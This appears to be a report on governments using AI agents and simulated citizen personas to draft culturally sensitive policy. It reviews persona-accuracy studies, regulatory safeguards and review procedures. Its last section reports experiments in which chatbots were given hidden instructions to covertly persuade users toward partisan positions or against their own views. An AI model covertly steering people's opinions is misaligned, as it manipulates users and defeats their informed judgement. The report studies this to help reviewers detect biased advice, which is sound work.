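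Raising overall satisfaction can be unfair to a minority. Suppose a change to the marriage proposal raises the scores of the ministry and the largest religious council by 2 each and lowers the separated wives' score by 3. The total rises by 1, so a model that adds the scores will adopt the change, and the final draft will not show that the wives objected. An official could prevent this by rejecting any change that lowers a stakeholder's score, or could at least keep the scores from every round as a record of the objection.

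### Reactions to red tape in three places

Personas are useful to a government only if they react as the people they represent would. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared personas' emotional responses with those of people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. The human data came from earlier experiments with 120 to 150 participants in each place. Participants learned that they would receive extra money, either at once or after a delay or extra paperwork, and software inferred their emotions from video of their faces.

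Ni and colleagues created 200 personas for each place and ran the scenario on four models. They compared each model's three strongest emotions with the three strongest in people:

overlap = emotions on both lists / emotions on either list

If people list fear, surprise and anger and the model lists anger, frustration and surprise, the lists share two of the four emotions named, so the overlap is 0.5. If two lists of three share only one emotion, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The table shows average overlaps, first for a plain English prompt and then for a prompt in the local language with a personal and cultural profile.

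| Model | Germany, plain | Germany, with profile | Mainland China, plain | Mainland China, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Picking three emotions at random from a list of ten would score 0.20 on average, so the results for mainland China may be no better than guessing. No model put fear among its top three emotions there. A similar mistake about marriage registration could lead a ministry to expect frustration instead of fear, and so to shorten the form rather than explain what it intended to do with the couples' names.

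In Hong Kong, the red tape had little effect on people's emotions. Without the profile, GPT-5 predicted that it would change half of those emotions. With the profile, GPT-5's share fell to 12%, but the share for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max rose from about 12% to 25%. Ni and colleagues conclude that simple cultural prompting is not enough and that such personas are not ready for culturally sensitive policymaking.

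The prompts may partly explain the poor results for China. Much of their cultural information consisted of scores on Hofstede's dimensions, and the sample prompts for Hong Kong and Beijing have the same scores. The Hong Kong prompt also includes an opinion on how well the Beijing Winter Olympics showed off "the city's" management. The human data cover only one scenario in a university, and an emotion that software reads from a face may differ from one that a model reports in words. The results are a good reason to distrust an untested persona, but a better profile might produce better results.

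### Attitudes to risk in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used choices between gambles, which are easier to score than emotions. They took survey data from Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing and gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city. The models then made the same nine or ten choices as the respondent. From these choices the researchers estimated r, a measure of risk aversion, using a standard formula for the value a person places on a reward x:

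U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Someone with an r of 0 cares only about average winnings, and someone with a higher r gives up more of them for safety.

| City | Respondents | r, real people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One choice in Dhaka was between an equal chance of winning 6 or 8 and an equal chance of winning 1 or 20. The first gamble is worth about as much as a certain 7, both to a person with the real average r of 0.310 and to a persona with GPT-4o's average of 0.825. The second is worth 8.7 to the person, who would take it, but only 5.4 to the persona, which would choose the first.

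The models overestimated risk aversion in every comparison but one of the eight, o1-mini in Hong Kong. Prompting in Chinese moved all four estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing further from the real values. One estimate rose from 0.357 to 0.951, while the true value was 0.130. Song and colleagues warn that governments relying on such personas could adopt overcautious policies. For example, a justice ministry might wrongly conclude that poor couples would never try an unfamiliar form of registration.

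The error for Dhaka may reflect the respondents' occupation more than Bangladeshi culture. The respondents there were all male taxi drivers, but the prompt gave only the persona's city and not his occupation. Drivers may be more willing to take risks than other men of their age and income. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones could do better.

In every city, the simulated attitudes to risk clustered around a single peak, and the distributions had similar shapes. The real distributions varied more and sometimes nearly had two peaks. In a city with two peaks, residents fall into two groups, and the average attitude describes neither group.

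### Right on average, wrong about the minority

Suppose the justice ministry asks 50 Muslims and 50 Hindus who married in religious ceremonies whether the state should require couples to register their marriages. They answer on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The table compares their answers with those from two faulty simulations.

| | Muslims | Hindus | Overall average |
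|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 answer 4, 10 answer 1 | 40 answer 4, 10 answer 1 | 3.4 |
| Too little variation | 20 answer 4, 30 answer 3 | 20 answer 4, 30 answer 3 | 3.4 |
| Stereotyped groups | 30 answer 4, 20 answer 1 | 50 answer 4 | 3.4 |

All three averages are the same. The simulation with too little variation omits the 20 strong opponents, so the minister would expect indifference and might be unprepared for a protest. The stereotyped simulation has the right number of opponents but makes all of them Muslim, so the minister would treat registration as a dispute with one religion and overlook the Hindus who object to it.

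The Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated Americans exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, according to the project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026).

In Baltimore, the answers of Bafna and colleagues' personas varied less than those of real residents, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. On a yes-or-no question, those figures would correspond to about 6% and 11% of respondents giving the less common answer. The personas' answers also showed Black residents keeping their windows open for less time than White residents, when the real difference was small and in the other direction. But the personas' answers often differed by race on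 the same questions as real residents' answers did (a correlation of 0.68), so a predicted difference is worth checking even though it may be false.

Further training on the 2025 survey helped GPT-4.1 identify the questions on which residents disagreed most, but the model still underestimated how much they disagreed. A cheaper remedy may be to ask the model about the group as a whole. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews research which found that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it one persona at a time. An official could therefore ask what share of Hindu couples would oppose registration, and why, instead of interviewing 50 simulated couples.

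Neither remedy helps much if the model's training data contain little about the subject. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested simulations for Verasight, a polling firm with a stake in the result. One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about Trump constantly, whereas a ministry would be tempted to simulate Roma couples' views on marriage registration because hardly anyone has polled them about it.

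### What a warning is worth

Simulated objections are easy to obtain and check. If a persona calls the phrase "informal unions" insulting, an official can telephone someone from the community and ask whether it is. The call takes a few minutes and, if the objection is correct, may prevent an insult to thousands of people. Personas do not need to be accurate on average for this purpose, as long as they raise some objections the official would have missed.

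The absence of objections is much weaker evidence. Suppose a fifth of a community would find a draft offensive. In a focus group of ten people drawn at random, the chance that at least one is offended is 89%. If the simulated personas vary so little that only one in fifty would object, the chance that any of ten personas raises the objection is 18%. An official who took the lack of objections as approval would usually publish the draft unchanged.

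Even accurate personas could not replace a consultation. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports on a project to test whether models can predict the full range of opinion in a group, including dissent. It points out that a high score would not settle whether governments should use the predictions, because legitimacy often depends on giving a voice to the people a decision affects. People in a consultation can also reject the question, propose a new option and later hold the minister to what she told them. The article warns that agencies short of money will gradually let simulations replace real engagement. That is a prediction, but Echo's speed and low cost make it plausible.

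The best evidence that simulations can improve real policy comes from emergency planning, a subject with little cultural content. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with a university's emergency team on a simulated graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 personas. The team distrusted the simulation at first but came to use its results to train volunteers, plan evacuations and decide on infrastructure, though not as forecasts. Early versions were useful partly because their mistakes prompted staff to explain things they knew but had never written down. A flawed persona of a Roma couple might help in the same way if the ministry showed it to Roma couples.

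Li and colleagues show that simulations changed a team's plans, but not that the new plans worked better. For public messages, it is hard to find evidence even that simulations change them. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which real citizens compared announcements revised with and without Echo's help. GovTech still recommends focus groups, so it could collect useful evidence at almost no cost. Officers could save the personas' objections before each focus group, then count how many of them the participants share and how many new objections the participants raise.

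## The safeguards that governments and researchers have proposed

Most safeguards for AI-assisted policy advice are voluntary. GovTech Singapore, for example, recommends that agencies keep holding focus groups, but agencies can ignore this. The binding rules mainly protect people who receive a decision on their own case, and few apply to a brief that a minister reads before proposing a law. Researchers have written more detailed procedures for such briefs, but these are also voluntary.

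### Which rules cover a policy brief

The rules for officials writing the brief on religious marriages would depend on where they work. The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles. German federal staff have guidelines from March 2025, the *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, which the digital ministry (BMDS) hosts. Canadian departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the European Union, the AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies.

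| Document | Who it addresses | Does it cover the marriage brief? |
|---|---|---|
| UK *AI Playbook* | Departments and other public bodies | Yes, but as guidance |
| German guidelines | Federal authorities and their staff | Yes, but as orientation; authorities can add binding instructions |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | No; departments may comply voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Not as a high-risk use; some published texts need a label |

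Canada defines most clearly which systems its safeguards cover. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover research, brainstorming or drafting. A department would therefore have to assess a system that summarised one separated wife's pension file, but not an agent that helped a minister decide whether separated wives in general should have a pension claim.

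The guide suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions. Those that comply would complete the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and publish the result before using the system. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which is 60, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, "high impact". With 60 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II, where some requirements are lighter.

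Questions about consultation account for only 10 of the 75 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still collect the other 65, or 87%, and receive the full deduction. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions an official who does not know how a system treats Roma couples could report a lower risk than one who had looked and found a problem. The questionnaire would still make the justice ministry write down whom the system affects, which is more than most guidance on policy advice requires.

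The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, including education, employment, public benefits, migration and justice, but advice to ministers is not among them. A system that helps a ministry write family law is therefore not high-risk unless the ministry also uses it for a listed purpose, even though a system that helps a judge research that law and apply it to a couple's case is.

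The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for the listed systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties themselves, such as risk management and human oversight, stay the same. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time. The dispute hardly matters for the marriage brief, because those duties would not apply to it on either timetable.

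Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an amendment that widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help a ministry check whether a model treats consultation responses from Hindus and Muslims alike, because the check might need data on respondents' religion, which European law protects strictly.

The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The German government applies this exception to its own work. *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), its written reply to opposition members of parliament, states that text does not normally need a label if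 staff have checked its content, style and quality.

The duty does not cover an internal brief, because the ministry does not publish it, or a public consultation paper once an official has reviewed the draft. The exception for reviewed drafts makes sense for factual errors, which a competent reviewer can remove, but less sense for framing. If the reviewer corrects two dates and leaves the choice of options as the agent wrote it, the public loses the right to know where that choice came from.

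### What reviewers have to check

The *AI Playbook* tells departments to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and to consider every source of bias, including unrepresentative data. It also tells them to engage under-represented people and those most likely to be harmed when they design and introduce a system. Central departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. These duties are sensible for a team building or buying a tool, but an official reviewing a draft brief also needs to know what to look for in it.

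*Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a draft guide for British officials from the Government Digital Service, comes closer. It asks officials to check that facts are correct, that groups receive fair and equal treatment, that the text contains no stereotypes or discriminatory language, and that it meets accessibility rules. A marriage brief could omit retrospective recognition and still pass all four checks. The guide also advises officials to use as few prompts as possible to save energy, so an official who followed it would skip the reworded prompts most likely to reveal the missing option.

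The UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) provides questions for managers who introduce AI tools and sorts the risks into six categories, from quality assurance to overreliance on technology. It advises managers to ask whether staff know the subject well enough to judge an output and whether deadlines will leave them time to do so. In a fictional example, a researcher named Jordan asks a model for findings that demonstrate a policy's positive impact. He receives a one-sided summary that matches his opinion and passes it to decision-makers, who later have to revise their choices. An official who asked a model for evidence that compulsory marriage registration protects wives would make the same mistake as Jordan.

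The German guidelines on bias go beyond listing offensive content and require staff to look for systematic errors and misrepresentation of groups. Staff may not use distorted material. When they use a model for research, they must know enough to question its output, and if they are unsure, they must check the information another way, for example with a knowledgeable colleague. A two-page handout recommends trying different wordings and avoiding leading questions. Its example of a leading question is how many flats stood empty in Berlin in 2022 and why rent control is to blame.

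The same handout advises against mentioning characteristics such as origin or gender in a prompt, because they can trigger prejudice in the answer. This is good advice for a question about job satisfaction, but it could be harmful for the marriage brief, since an agent that nobody asks about Roma couples may not mention them. The guidelines also suggest that using several AI systems can help identify errors in any one of them, but the benefit is limited because different companies' models often make the same mistake.

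German authorities can turn this guidance into binding rules for their own staff, and the government's reply to parliament lists many that have. The economics ministry, for instance, lets employees use the federal AI platform only after a two-hour course of five modules, each ending in a test. The finance ministry's instructions stress labelling duties and each employee's personal editorial responsibility.

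Marsh reviewed official guidance from Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the EU and concluded that it too often endorses oversight without specifying how to carry it out. He argues that the British playbook assumes a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. The German guidelines leave authorities to decide which steps can use AI without making a decision untraceable. He found documents from the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice similarly vague. The Swiss guidance impressed him more because it requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on a model's results, though he would like more detail on how they would do so.

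The criticism is slightly unfair to the German handout, which gives some practical instructions, and to the British toolkit, which Marsh does not discuss. But it is right about the marriage brief. None of these documents includes instructions for a reviewer to check which options are missing, whose definition of the problem the draft adopts, or what the agent found and discarded. Marsh also asks what a reader should do with a label saying that AI helped write a text. A minister who learns only that an agent was involved has no reason to doubt one paragraph more than another.

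### A procedure for one brief

In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch wrote its own guidelines to try to supply the missing detail. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh ask staff to treat every output as a first draft that reflects choices the staff did not make, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. They say organisations should learn together from the resulting records.

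An official first decides whether the procedure applies. It does if the output could affect the goal of the work, the judgment of whose interests matter most, the account of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, or the reasons for a recommendation. Copying the number of registered marriages from a report into a table would not require the procedure, but the marriage brief would, because the output could affect all five. Helming and Marsh advise applying the procedure in doubtful cases.

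The team then names an owner, who does the work and is responsible for it, and a checker, who may be more senior or know more about AI. Both must understand how a model can influence a conclusion. Helming and Marsh warn that a checker who does not know the subject may accept an argument because it sounds convincing. For the marriage brief, the ministry would do well to choose a checker who knows family law and has worked with the communities concerned.

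In the guidelines' example about traffic congestion, the owner lists the stakeholders and trade-offs before using a chatbot, sends the list to the checker and marks anything added later. The owner of the marriage brief might list separated wives; Muslim, Hindu, Sikh and Roma couples; religious scholars; feminist groups; and registrars. The checker can then see how the agent changed the owner's view of the problem, but not what the owner and the agent both overlooked.

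Next, the owner challenges the agent's answers. She could ask it how to protect the poorer spouse, then how to treat all faiths equally, then how to keep the state out of religious ceremonies, and compare the options it gives. She could also have it criticise each option from the standpoint of each group on her list, or rate a submission with and without its author's name. Helming and Marsh also want her to use methods without AI, such as databases and discussions with experts. The manager in their example asks experts for their own proposals before showing them the chatbot's shortlist, so that the shortlist does not determine which options they discuss. The ministry could do the same with a women's refuge and several religious councils.

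The owner keeps a short record of what the model contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other framings she considered. Helming and Marsh prescribe no template, but a record for the marriage brief might look like this invented example.

| What the agent produced | How the owner tested it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's protection as the main issue | Asked again about equal treatment of faiths | The brief opens with both issues |
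| Three options, all for future marriages | Asked a refuge and two councils for their proposals | Added retrospective recognition |
| "Experts broadly agree" on civil ceremonies | Traced the claim to eight articles, six from one legal tradition | Deleted the claim |
| A low rating for a religious council's case for registration | Removed the council's name and asked again | Kept the argument |
| No account of Roma couples' views | Telephoned a Roma organisation, which could not reply in time | The brief states the gap |

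The checker reads the record with the draft and returns both if the challenges look superficial. If the person approving a text cannot point to any alternative framing that the team considered, the approval may be a rubber stamp. Helming and Marsh insist that managers allow time for this check in the normal schedule, even under pressure.

From time to time, the whole team compares a sample of its briefs and records, which can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single document. In the traffic example, most answers began with congestion pricing, and disability groups appeared only when someone asked about them. A family policy team might discover that its last six briefs all began with the consent of two individuals. To address convergence, Helming and Marsh recommend treating such similarity between colleagues' results as a sign of shared influence rather than consensus.

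This is the most usable of the proposed safeguards, because an outsider could check whether a ministry had followed it. However, Helming and Marsh wrote mainly for chatbot users, and they acknowledge that their examples may not fit agents. For an agent, the owner's record would also have to cover its searches and the sources it discarded.

Rewording a question cannot supply what is missing from both the model and its sources. The procedure is a reasonable design, but Helming and Marsh illustrate it with an invented scene and give no test results.

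### Finding the people whom the model left out

A set of five principles from Stellenbosch University in South Africa deals more directly with missing people. Fourie and colleagues call it CRAFT, for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that a ministry chooses the model, data and tasks itself and can still work without the model. Rigour means checking output against original sources and with human experts. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.

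Fourie and colleagues define fairness as requiring that a group's under-representation in a model does not carry through into policy. At each stage, from collecting information to drafting, officials should ask who or what the model has probably under-represented or misrepresented, and then bring in relevant sources outside the model, which would not normally include a second model.

The evidence collected for the marriage brief could include a refuge's case notes, with names removed, and interviews in Urdu or Romani. At the interpretation stage, someone from the community could explain whether a couple who never registered were refusing the state's authority or assumed that the ceremony was enough. When the agent merges responses into themes, the official could check that objections from a small group still appear under that group's name. When reviewing the final draft, she could ask whether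 the people described as living in "informal unions" would accept the term.

The principle is limited because the official must suspect a gap before she can fill it. Fourie and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that the people affected can themselves identify excluded groups and perspectives. Fairness therefore depends on transparency, because those people can do this only if they see the draft or know how the ministry produced it.

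Fourie and colleagues want fuller disclosure when a model contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only corrected grammar. Their own note discloses that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, drafted the summary table and assisted with the final edit. A similar note on the marriage brief would show a religious council which parts to read most sceptically. This would be more useful than a general label, but the brief would not need such a note under the German exception for reviewed text.

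Some governments have committed to consulting particular communities. New Zealand's *Algorithm Charter*, launched in July 2020, commits the agencies that sign it to include a Māori perspective when they develop and use algorithms. This commitment is in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. Signatories also promise to consult people affected by their algorithms. The charter is voluntary, and agencies apply it according to the likelihood and severity of harm, so a drafting tool may receive less attention than a system that scores benefit claims.

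Other consultation duties apply to the policy itself, whatever tools officials used to prepare it. Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, and to seek their free, prior and informed consent, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. The declaration is not a treaty, and national courts may read domestic duties more narrowly. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the constitutional duty to consult does not apply to lawmaking. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the declaration.

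For culturally sensitive advice, the advantage of attaching a duty to the policy is that a ministry cannot escape it by arguing that its agent only drafted a document. But the duty protects only the groups that the law recognises. The Roma, Hindu and Muslim couples in the marriage brief have no treaty comparable to Waitangi. The Council of Europe's convention on national minorities obliges the states that have joined it to enable these minorities to take part in public affairs that affect them, but several states have decided which minorities it covers, and France has not signed it.

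If a ministry consults people before the agent searches for options, their proposals can shape the search. Once the agent has produced four options, people will mostly discuss those. At either stage, women who want a share of the house may prefer to speak without the religious council present.

### Governments define bias differently

All these safeguards rely on officials being able to recognise bias, but governments do not agree on what it is. British and German guidance mostly associates it with discrimination, stereotypes and unrepresentative data. The United States has adopted a different definition for the models its federal agencies buy.

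President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Vendors must provide, among other things, a summary of how the model works and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles.

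The order's demand for visible judgements would appeal to critics of hidden influence anywhere. But the order also labels diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and counts ideas such as systemic racism and intersectionality among its elements. Canada's impact assessment includes a question about how a system performs for clients with a range of "intersectional identity factors". Tuning a model to look for combined disadvantages of religion, sex and poverty would therefore help a Canadian department with its assessment, but the vendor might have to explain that choice to an American department.

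China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid content that threatens national unity, and prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, sets out how developers should test for compliance. At least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. Developers must also show that a model refuses no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, customs and ethnic groups.

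The measures apply to services offered to the public, so a Chinese ministry's internal tool could fall outside them. But public services and internal tools often use the same underlying models, and a foreign government that downloads a Chinese model may also get the effects of this tuning. On the marriage brief, such a model might avoid insulting any faith but be of little help in deciding how far a religious community should govern its own affairs.

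Unlike most of the guidance on reviewing a brief, the American order and the Chinese measures are binding, but they take effect mainly through developers and vendors. A certificate that a model meets either set of rules would be little evidence that the model suits the population the justice ministry serves. The ministry needs a test that an official can apply to a document, such as whether the brief gives every position with serious support among the people affected, and the reasons for it. People may disagree about what counts as "serious support", but the test would at least lead the reviewer to the omission that the British checklist misses.

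### The cost in time

The usual objection to detailed checks is that officials adopted AI to save time and have none to spare. Marsh accepts that safeguards add work to an already difficult and often bureaucratic process, but he argues that some friction is an essential part of democracy because it allows outsiders to scrutinise how a government reached its decision. This argument is persuasive for a law on marriage, but much less so for routine matters such as office parking.

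Whether a ministry has time for the checks depends on what it does with the time an agent saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent cuts the work on a brief from 20 hours to six. If the owner spends four hours on challenges and the record, and the checker spends two, the brief takes 12 hours and the ministry still saves eight. But if the ministry has already cut staff on the assumption that a brief takes six hours, nobody has time for the checks. The British toolkit describes a manager, Robert, who makes this kind of mistake. He cuts his team because it has AI assistants, and the remaining staff struggle to manage both the tools and the work that still needs people.

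Under the German guidelines, authorities should weigh the effort of checking against the improvement in quality. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much a check will improve a brief until someone has done it. A ministry could instead decide by subject, requiring the full procedure for family law, religion, language, migration and minority rights, and a lighter check elsewhere. Helming and Marsh expect officials to follow their steps once for each piece of work, not for every prompt, which also limits the effort.

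Some measures take very little time. Listing the affected groups before the agent starts might take ten minutes, and saving the agent's searches takes almost no time. The list has to come first because an official who has read the agent's draft can no longer write down what she would have thought without it. The searches have to be saved as the agent runs them so that the ministry can inspect them later.

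## Experiments on whether people catch biased advice

Human review protects a minister from a slanted brief only if reviewers notice the slant and act on it. Researchers have tested whether people do this. In some experiments, they gave people a model with a known bias and measured how far opinions or choices moved. In others, they gave professionals biased recommendations that the professionals were free to reject. Most participants were members of the public, recruiters, bank staff or caseworkers, and most judged something simpler than a policy brief, so the results do not apply directly to a ministry.

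### A slanted model and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant first divided the money alone, then submitted the split to a chatbot for comment, discussed it and chose a final split. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told the participants that it might be biased.

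The table shows the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people who talked to a model biased toward the opposing political side.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The Democrats moved about $8.4 million of a $100 million budget out of education and welfare after a conversation that typically took five messages. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the changes in education clearly differed from those made by people who used the neutral model.

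A second task more closely resembled the brief on religious marriages. Participants used the same chatbot to learn about obscure policies, which for some included covenant marriage, a form of marriage in three American states that couples can leave only on limited grounds. Four fifths of the first questions asked what the policy was, as an official new to the subject might. On policies that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift towards support were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for Democrats who used the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98, e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On policies that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved both parties in the liberal direction, so a plain explanation of an unfamiliar policy can evidently shift opinion without any instruction to persuade.

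About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias made them less susceptible to it. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and people who spot bias may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, it is some evidence against assuming that officials who notice bias in a model's advice will automatically discount it.

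The slant was also hard to find in the wording. The three versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but framed the choice differently. The conservative version referred to "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one to a more equitable society. A reviewer who searched the marriage brief for loaded language would probably approve both a version about protecting wives and one about religious freedom.

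Fisher and colleagues told their model to be partisan, and an ordinary model's cultural bias is likely to be milder. They also measured opinions immediately after the conversations. Their results show that a short conversation can move people's opinions towards a model's bias, but not how large this effect is for the models that ministries use.

### Eight weeks of passing remarks

A much larger experiment seems to point the other way. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation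 offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, effects of these sizes would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st and 64th percentiles, respectively.

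The hidden arguments had little effect partly because they were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in this group increased a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people the arguments reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation versus 212 in the open one, and they came while the user was thinking about something else.

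Differences in what users wanted from the model explain most of the apparent conflict between Velez's results and those of Fisher and colleagues. Fisher's mayors came to discuss the budget and had the model's comments fresh in mind when they decided, while Velez's participants came to plan a trip or ask about their finances. An official who asks an agent for a brief on religious marriages is much more like the mayors, because every paragraph of the brief concerns the subject on which the model may be biased.

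A smaller test within the same project fits the official's position better than either headline figure. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a direct question might have roughly this effect, though a minister's staff would probably know more about the subject than most people know about social media.

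People also changed their minds when they could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. After the open conversation, participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than did participants who had chatted with it about autumn. If people can recognise persuasion and still move by 21 points, a note on a brief saying that the model may have a point of view is unlikely to cancel its influence, although there is nothing wrong with being persuaded by a good argument.

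Velez and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's text, where outside auditors could detect it. This holds for arguments that a model adds, but much less for options that it leaves out. An omission can also affect policy without changing anyone's opinion, since a minister whose views on marriage have not changed will still choose among the three options she is given.

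### Professionals who were free to say no

The usual reply to concerns about biased advice is that officials are professionals and the model only advises them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this argument with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

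The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of prediction system, both statistical models rather than language models. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, with the help of the generic system, the fair one or neither. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

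Even when a system gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without any system, they had favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the discriminatory system reversed it. The fair system did not remove the bias over nationality, and with the discriminatory system the professionals also chose against Italians.

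People who reject much of a system's advice can still be biased by it. Suppose that reviewers compare 100 pairs of equally good applicants, a man and a woman in each. Unaided, they choose the man 47 times. With a system that always recommends the man, they choose him 54 times. They have rejected 46 recommendations, which looks like independent judgement, but they now favour men instead of women. A ministry that counted how often its officials overrode or edited an agent's drafts could likewise mistake a high count for independent judgement.

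The experiment also tested a fairly strong form of transparency. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. A label saying that AI helped to write a brief gives officials less information than this. Even so, these users followed the system no less than others followed the fair one.

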